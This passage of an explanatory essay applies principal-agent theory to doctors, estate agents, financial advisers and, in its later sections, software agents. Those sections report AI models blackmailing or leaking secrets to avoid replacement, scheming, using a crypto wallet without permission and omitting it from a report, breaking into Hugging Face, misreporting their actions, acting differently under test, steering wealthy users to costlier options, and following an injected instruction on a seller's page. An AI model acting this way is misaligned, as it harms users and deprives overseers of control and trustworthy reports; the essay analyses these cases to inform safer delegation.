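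Frakes and colleagues also found little difference in high-value care between physicians and other officers. This is evidence against the possibility that physicians' poorer health hid a large effect of knowledge on unnecessary tests. If physicians were less healthy and needed more care, both their health and their knowledge should have led them to receive much more high-value care. Knowledge may still have a larger effect than estimated in the smaller groups. With only 1,095 yearly records of physicians with diabetes, the true effect on receiving the full set of checks could be as high as 5 percentage points. Even then, more than a third of these physicians would not have received the full set.

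### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results for caesareans are similar. The statistically significant differences in the military records ranged from 6 to 15% of the average rate, and Johnson and Rehavi's figure is about 10%. The studies differ mainly in what they compare these figures with.

Johnson and Rehavi treat physician mothers as roughly well-informed patients. On that assumption, any caesareans other mothers have beyond the physician mothers' rate are a loss caused by ignorance and the obstetrician's incentives. A 10% reduction across the country would prevent many operations. Frakes and colleagues instead compare physician mothers with the guideline. If about 30% of mothers have a caesarean and the right rate is at most 15%, a 10% reduction lowers the rate to 27% and removes at most a fifth of the excess, so most of the excess must have some other cause.

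Johnson and Rehavi's comparison is more relevant for judging an agent, because a perfect agent has to match the principal's fully informed choice, which may differ from what a guideline recommends. The World Health Organization's range describes a whole population and doesn't identify which women should have the operation. Johnson and Rehavi think the best rate for society may be lower than the physicians' rate, because physicians, like other insured patients, don't pay the full cost of their care.

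Patients may also accept some unnecessary tests because military patients pay nothing for them, and an informed patient may think a useless blood test isn't worth an argument. Frakes and colleagues reply that many of these tests require a separate visit on another day, which most people would rather avoid. Their results for high-value care are also harder to explain this way. Fewer than half of the officers with heart disease had enough statins, which lower cholesterol, to cover 80% of the year, and physicians did no better. Some may have stopped because of side effects, but others probably knew they should take the tablets and didn't. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported in 2019 that Anupam Jena, one of the study's three authors, thought doctors had "the same difficulties patients do". He suggested reminders and calls from a nurse, which help people act on what they already know.

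Two groups can also choose a treatment at similar rates but for different patients. In the operation example, a patient and a loyal surgeon, each deciding alone, both choose the operation half the time, yet they disagree on half of the patients. Physician mothers might have almost as many caesareans as other mothers, but in more suitable cases. The better health of the physicians in California fits this possibility. Better selection of cases can't explain the results for tests before minor operations, because the recommended number of tests is zero for nearly everyone.

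### When habit decides for everyone

Frakes and colleagues describe physicians' choices as an upper limit on what informing patients could achieve. They caution that this may not hold if doctors and hospitals have fixed ways of treating people, because one informed patient may then receive the same care as everyone else. Suppose a hospital's checklist requires a chest X-ray before every cataract operation. Patients who are physicians will have the X-ray too, so comparing them with other patients would suggest that information makes no difference. But if most patients knew that the X-ray was useless and complained, the hospital might change the checklist, and the rate could fall to zero.

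The study therefore measures the effect of one patient knowing more, which may be much smaller than the effect of everybody knowing more. Frakes and colleagues say they know of no successful programme on that scale. Johnson and Rehavi accept the same limit on their findings, since even a patient who is a physician can depart only so far from standard practice. Caesareans in the United States rose from about 20% to 32% of births over the period they studied, and they doubt that patients' knowledge or doctors' fees changed enough to explain the rise.

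The studies do conflict on the effect of doctors' financial incentives. Military doctors on a base receive a salary, while civilian doctors off the base more often earn a fee for each service. If knowledge protects patients from doctors who profit from treatment, physician patients should differ most from other patients when treated off the base. Frakes and colleagues found no consistent sign of this for caesareans or chest X-rays, and one result was in the opposite direction. The Californian evidence on incentives depends on very few births, so it remains uncertain whether informed patients escape the influence of their doctors' incentives.

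The lower caesarean rate among physicians in the military also didn't come from choosing obstetricians who perform fewer. If anything, they chose obstetricians with higher rates, perhaps because they wanted someone experienced in case they needed the operation. Frakes and colleagues think the modest benefit probably came from better choices during treatment. An ordinary patient would find that hard to copy, because it requires understanding the situation as it develops.

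### How much ordinary patients can learn

Patients know much less about their treatment than physicians do. Frakes and colleagues cite a study in which only 19% of patients with colorectal cancer understood that chemotherapy was unlikely to cure them. In another, patients were due to have a narrowed heart artery widened, and only 3% understood the procedure.

Explanations may not close much of this gap. In a 1992 study, a neurosurgeon gave teaching sessions to 106 patients before neck or back operations. The patients scored an average of 43.5% on a basic written test immediately afterwards, even though they had not needed to find or judge the information themselves.

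Published records of hospitals' and surgeons' results have also had mixed effects. Most patients never look at them. Some studies found that providers with better results gained patients, while others found little or no change. Where the records did have an effect, employers and insurers, rather than patients, may have been responding to them.

These findings weaken one argument for informing the patient instead of the agent. Facts may be easier to pass on than preferences, as Gafni and colleagues argued, but a patient who scores 43.5% on a basic test has not learned most of them. Physicians' choices therefore overstate what better explanations would achieve for individual patients.

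### Estate agents who sell their own homes

Someone who hires an estate agent faces a clearer conflict. Suppose a house would sell today for $300,000, and the agent keeps 1.5% of the price. Waiting for an offer 3.7% higher would bring the owner another $11,100 but the agent only about $167. If waiting means more viewings and advertising, the agent may prefer to sell today. An owner who doesn't know the market has trouble telling whether advice to sell now is honest.

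In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared houses that real estate agents sold for clients with houses that agents sold for themselves. After adjusting for recorded differences between the houses, they found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Most owners would accept that delay for that much more money.

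Real estate agents have the same skill whether they sell their own houses or their clients', so comparing the two mainly isolates conflicting interests. The comparison is imperfect because agents may maintain their own houses better in ways that sales records miss, and they know how long they are willing to wait for a sale but have to guess this for a client. The client's ignorance also matters, since an owner who knew what the house could fetch would refuse to sell too cheaply. A much higher commission on the last few thousand dollars of the price would reduce the conflict even if the owner learned nothing.

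### Advisers who follow their own poor advice

Financial advisers often face a similar conflict. Many don't charge clients directly but earn commissions on the funds they sell, which gives them a reason to recommend expensive funds. Australia and the United Kingdom responded by banning such commissions. If the conflict alone explained their recommendations, advisers would be expected to invest their own money differently from their clients' money.

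*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invest their own money just as they advise their clients to. They trade often, buy funds that have recently done well, prefer expensive, actively managed funds, and diversify too little. After costs and adjusting for risk, both advisers and clients earned about 3% a year less than they could have expected from cheap index funds.

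The records behind this result cover 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013, according to a 2018 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues. Advisers paid average fund fees of 2.43% a year, and clients paid 2.36%. The average client had 55,300 Canadian dollars invested, so a shortfall of 3% cost about 1,660 dollars a year.

These advisers seem to have believed their own advice, rather than holding bad funds only to persuade clients that the funds were good. Clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser showed it to them, and advisers kept investing in much the same way after they left the industry. The average adviser would even have earned more by copying the clients' portfolios.

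Advisers also seem to influence how their clients behave, which Linnainmaa and colleagues checked using cases in which an adviser died or retired. When they ranked advisers by how well the advisers' own investments performed before fees, clients of the worst tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the best tenth. The American government's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated that removing conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement savings by one percentage point a year. A client may therefore gain more from finding an adviser with sounder beliefs than from only finding one without commissions.

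Of all these comparisons, this one comes closest to isolating the expert's own errors. Advisers who invest for themselves know their own wishes and have little reason to cheat themselves, although they receive commission on their own purchases. Linnainmaa and colleagues caution that conflicts of interest may still matter for some advisers, and other studies have found that such conflicts distort advice. Firms that profit from expensive funds could also hire advisers who sincerely believe in those funds, in which case the firm would have a conflict of interest even if every adviser were honest. Linnainmaa and colleagues think this doesn't explain their results, because the advisers they studied were independent franchisees whom the firms did little to screen.

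Clients often ask an expert, "What would you do in my place?" The answer can reveal a conflict of interest, but it won't show the client that the expert is wrong. An honest estate agent who would turn down the offer on their own house will say so, and the client will avoid a loss. But an honest adviser who mistakenly believes in expensive funds will recommend them again, and the client may trust the advice even more. To discover the mistake, the client needs evidence from outside the relationship, such as the returns on a cheap index fund.

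## Delegating decisions to software agents

People now delegate decisions to software agents, which are language models that can search, buy and run other programs for a user. Such an agent draws no salary and has no career to protect, so it lacks the motives that contract theorists worry about most. But it can still cost its principal money without any conflict of interest, as can a financial adviser who honestly believes in expensive funds. It may misinterpret what the principal wants, and it does much of its work out of the principal's sight.

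### Divergence without self-interest

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, and so no wish for leisure, perks or a bigger department. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly argues that people have values of their own, while software has only the objectives its developers program into it. Both still expect software to depart from what its principal wants.

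Darapaneni and colleagues give three reasons why delegating to a software agent creates a principal-agent problem. Nobody can write out an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without resolving them. The agent also acts on material that the principal never sees and might have rejected. Finally, the principal sees the results but not the steps that led to them.

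In one example, a manufacturer lets an agent reorder supplies, spending up to 50,000 rupees per order. One seller's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the firm's monthly review. If every order is at the limit, the firm overpays by about 8,300 rupees per order, or 333,000 in total, although the agent gains nothing. A clerk who misread the page would have overpaid on one order, but the agent repeats the mistake until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

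The seller in this story had an interest, and the company that built the agent may have one too. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points out that users expect an agent to act for them, although developers' design choices influence what it does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from the principal, who authorises it to act. A customer's agent may therefore run on a vendor's computers and follow the vendor's design. For LaCroix, this means it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without specifying for whom.

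The surgery example has the same result if the private gain of 1.5 goes to someone other than the agent. Suppose a hospital that profits from operations gives patients a program that adds 1.5 to the value of operating and assumes every patient has an average recovery cost. The program recommends surgery to everyone, and the patients' average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay is useless for software agents, which leaves human review and built-in limits as ways to control them. But incentives can still work on the company behind the agent. For example, a hospital that had to pay a penalty for every failed operation would have a reason to change its program.

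### Dispositions that act like interests

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), a position paper, argues that training can leave software with goals nobody intended, such as self-preservation. It cites tests from 2025 in which researchers put language models in simulated workplaces and threatened to replace them, or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer in the tests sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

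They call it "scheming" when an agent deliberately withholds or distorts information to pursue such a goal, and argue that economists already have names for its two main forms. The first is hidden action, where the agent works against the principal now and conceals it. The second is hidden information, where the agent conceals what type of agent it is by behaving well to win trust it can exploit later.

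The cited tests put models in contrived situations where misconduct was the only way to reach a goal. They are evidence that models can behave this way, but they do not measure how often models would do so in ordinary work. It is also unclear whether the models have lasting goals or only habits that resemble goals.

Whether a software agent has a stable goal or a collection of habits doesn't matter for judging a single choice. A program with an acquired leaning towards surgery worth 1.5 recommends the same operations as a surgeon who earns a fee. It does matter for choosing a remedy, because an agent with a stable goal should respond predictably to rewards and penalties, while one with a collection of habits may not. Rauba and colleagues think it reasonable to treat models as maximisers of utility, because developers train them to optimise an objective. Reusens and colleagues review contrary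 evidence. Models' choices can change with the wording of a request, and experiments have found models more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented.

A principal who is unsure what drives an agent's choices can still restrict what the agent is able to do. If the purchasing system rejects any order above 50,000 rupees, such an order will fail whether the agent places it out of self-interest, habit or confusion.

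### Assistants that respond to wealth

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal assistants recommend more expensive options to people who seem rich. They invented 32 users by combining two possible values for each of five traits: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of the 16 wealthy users had a counterpart who was in financial trouble but otherwise the same. The users' requests did not indicate their income.

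Priyanshu and colleagues tested 13 models as assistants in about 325,000 runs, varying how much the assistant could learn about the user. The assistant recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Prices were the same for everybody, so the assistant could affect what a user paid only through its recommendations.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every field where the model gave enough valid answers. The table shows how much higher the average recommended price was for wealthy users than for poor ones when the assistant could look up all five traits.

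| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid answers |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

These are large differences for flights that cost between $91 and $883. More capable models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect. GPT-5-nano, a small model, looked up the users' finances but made little use of them when recommending flights.

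A gap like this isn't necessarily an agency loss, because a rich traveller may well prefer a more comfortable seat, and a perfect agent would then recommend one. The evidence is clearer for users who said they wanted the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy ones and $128 to the poor ones. Nothing in the request justified the $208 difference, though it isn't the excess over the cheapest fare, because both figures are averages over several recommendations. The assistants' responses rarely disclosed that anything besides price had affected the recommendations.

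Asking for the cheapest flight removed most of the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, leaving only about $20. A price limit in dollars worked better, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with the user's money, and a dollar limit rules out that interpretation. They didn't test whether telling the model to ignore the user's wealth would work.

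Hiding information from the assistant had mixed effects. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked access to the user's finances, the gap for flights fell below about $20. Blocking other traits left most of that gap, and blocking the user's job raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40%, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial details. Assistants that could read only the user's emails still inferred wealth from them. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gap for flights was $248 when the assistant could open two emails and $59 when it could open all of them. It seems to have read the financial emails first, with the others then weakening their effect.

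The users were imaginary and either clearly rich or clearly poor, which may exaggerate the effect, and each exchange consisted of a single request. Even so, the experiment shows a risk of telling an agent about oneself that the surgery example left out. In that example, learning the recovery cost always improved the surgeon's choice. These assistants, without being told to and without earning a commission, sometimes used what they learned to guess at a preference, and then followed the guess instead of the user's actual request.

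### Can logging close the gap?

A developer can record everything a program does, read its trained parameters, and run it again on the same case, while a patient cannot do any of this with a surgeon. If agency loss comes from hidden actions and hidden information, complete records might seem to remove it.

Rauba and colleagues reply that seeing a model's internal states doesn't guarantee understanding them. Researchers can read every number in a large model and still struggle to work out what the model computes with them. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this text doesn't always reflect how they reached the answer, and some newer designs reason without producing any text.

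Monitoring also takes time and effort. Rauba and colleagues wrote that models could then complete tasks alone that would take a human about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier. Longer tasks take longer to check, and if checking takes longer than doing the task, the principal might as well do it. Rauba and colleagues add that if monitoring took no time or effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

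Many results are much easier to check than to produce. A traveller, for example, can compare the fare a software agent chose with the other fares on the list. Imperfect records are useful too, since Holmstrom's result about signals implies that even noisy evidence of what an agent did is worth using if it is free.

Testers can also check a software agent for bias without understanding its internal states. Priyanshu and colleagues detected the effect of wealth by repeating a request and changing only the information the assistant had about the user. This would be harder to do with a human travel agent, who would notice 32 nearly identical customers asking the same question. The method can reveal a bias that neither the developer nor the model has reported. It is less reliable if models behave differently when they detect a test, as some did in research that Rauba and colleagues cite. It also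 takes many runs, so a regulator or consumer organisation is better placed to use it than an individual user.

Most users can't inspect an agent themselves and have to rely on its developer or on outside researchers. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would give four research organisations access to experimental models, training data, code and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models hide unwanted behaviour. But it can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. Because users rely on these researchers to inspect models for them, the researchers are agents too, and OpenAI controls part of what they see.

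Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of how much to review. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors spread when later actions build on earlier mistakes that nobody caught, which the number β represents. The average cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

If *h* is less than *c*, this is smallest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), or at *a* = 1 if the formula gives a value above 1. If *h* is greater than *c*, the principal should review everything. The table uses a review cost of 1 and a β of 1.5.

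| Expected harm, *h* | Best share to leave unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.73 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The best policy costs only slightly less than reviewing nothing when harm is low, but skipping reviews doubles the total cost when harm approaches the cost of a review. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated *h* or β for real agents. A principal can use the model to decide whether to err toward more or less review, but not to set an exact rate.

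### Chains of agents

Software agents often delegate in turn. One model divides a task, gives the parts to other models, and combines their results. Rauba and colleagues argue that the supervising model then faces the usual difficulties of a principal. Each subordinate has its own instructions, tools and documents, and the supervisor sees only what the subordinate reports. The supervisor can't read everything, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long texts.

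Small losses at each stage can add up. If each agent in a chain preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after *k* agents is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε at 3%, Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%, assuming no agent corrects an earlier one's mistake. If someone compared the final result with the original request and caught nine errors in ten, the ten-agent loss would fall to 2.6%.

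A second model may not catch many of the first one's mistakes, because models tend to make similar ones. Priyanshu and colleagues found that models from different companies largely agreed on which users should get expensive recommendations. Among wealthy users, the correlation between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.84. A traveller who asked one model to check the other's advice would often get the same answer. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend that at least one agent in every chain check its work against an independent source. They also recommend that no agent pass on more authority than it received, so that an error far down the chain can't do more damage than the original principal was willing to risk.

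Adding a link to a chain of delegation can improve decisions. Dessein's regional director did so, but only because the director's preferences lay between those of headquarters and the manager. Adding a second AI model with the same preferences as the first wouldn't bring that benefit.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that did more than their principals had authorised. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI had asked an internal research model in June to update an app for trading cryptocurrency. The model needed tokens to test the app, failed to get free ones, and used someone's test wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the model left the spending out of its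 report. A principal who read only the model's report would not have known about the spending. This is the kind of hidden action that Holmstrom analysed, though without any evident private gain.

In a more serious case in July, OpenAI agents left a test of their cybersecurity skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source software. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the agents as trying to complete their assignment. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

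In September, OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six cases (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It published four more in October. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

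In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends reports that the model had also become less likely to abandon a task halfway, and that Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the problem of the teacher whose school rewards only test scores. It is probably easier to measure whether an agent finished a task than whether it should have stopped to ask, so training may reward persistence more reliably than restraint.

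OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions and train it further, rewarding the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Rauba and colleagues had argued in January that adjusting training rewards could not fully solve the problem, because it had not prevented models from acquiring unwanted goals.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company failed to protect the public from its agents. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of them more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have.

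These cases show that capable agents sometimes exceed their authority, but not how often. The figure of 80 means little without the number of tests, and a company that publishes its incidents will look worse than one that doesn't. Many of the cases also arose in testing, where developers may give agents harder tasks than ordinary users would.

### Conditions for delegating

A principal can delegate sensibly to software without deciding whether it has goals. Five conditions reduce the risk, and all of them apply to human experts too.

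The principal should delegate a bounded class of decisions, as a patient consents to a particular operation rather than to whatever the surgeon thinks best. Herrmann and colleagues proved that delegating every decision requires almost complete agreement with the agent, while delegating a few kinds requires much less. Delegation theorists found that a simple cap often improves an expert's choices, and a price limit restrained the travel assistants better than any other instruction. The limit has to cover the total as well as each action. The manufacturer capped each order at 50,000 rupees but didn't limit the number of orders. A monthly limit of 200,000 rupees would have stopped the agent after four maximum-size orders and cut the overpayment from 333,000 rupees to 33,000.

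Someone should be able to check the results at reasonable cost. This condition comes from contract theory, in which rewards and penalties work only if they depend on evidence of what the agent did. Rauba and colleagues' argument about monitoring costs also supports it. Checking a random sample may be enough. If the manufacturer had compared one order in ten with market prices, it would have had about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of missing all forty bad orders. When the principal can't judge the work, as with surgery, a hospital or an independent colleague has to check it.

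The agent's errors should be reversible, or at least do little harm. Suppose delegating a purchase saves the principal time worth $2, and the agent buys the wrong thing once in 20 times. If a mistake costs $100, the average loss is $5 per purchase, and the principal should not delegate. If the principal can return the item for $10, the average loss falls to $0.50, and delegation is worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of incomplete objectives supports this condition, because their method of correcting the agent step by step fails if the agent can do lasting damage between steps. This condition depends on the previous one, because the principal can only undo a mistake if they notice it in time.

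The agent should be able to ask what the principal wants, and should ask when the answer could change its decision. Health economists showed why even a loyal agent needs this ability, and Ellis and Huang found that people's written instructions leave out much of what they want. Ferreira argues that an assistant must judge whether to act, ask, wait or do nothing, under a mandate that the user can revoke at any time. Asking can also ease the conflict between persistence and restraint that OpenAI described. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in a task worth 10. Getting past the obstacle is acceptable in nine cases out of ten and does harm worth 200 in the tenth. Giving up yields 0, and pressing on yields 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 on average. If being asked reduces the principal's payoff by 1, asking first and continuing only with approval yields 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

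Finally, the principal should know who gains from the agent's choices. The study of Californian births supports this, since obstetricians' incentives appeared to affect mainly the mothers who knew less. For a software agent, the developer should disclose payments from sellers and any commercial aims built into the design. But disclosing payments wouldn't have exposed the travel assistants, which had nothing to gain, or the Canadian financial advisers, who believed their own advice, so principals also need evidence of how the agent chooses. A developer could publish tests like those of Priyanshu and colleagues, and a human adviser could publish a record of past recommendations and how they turned out.
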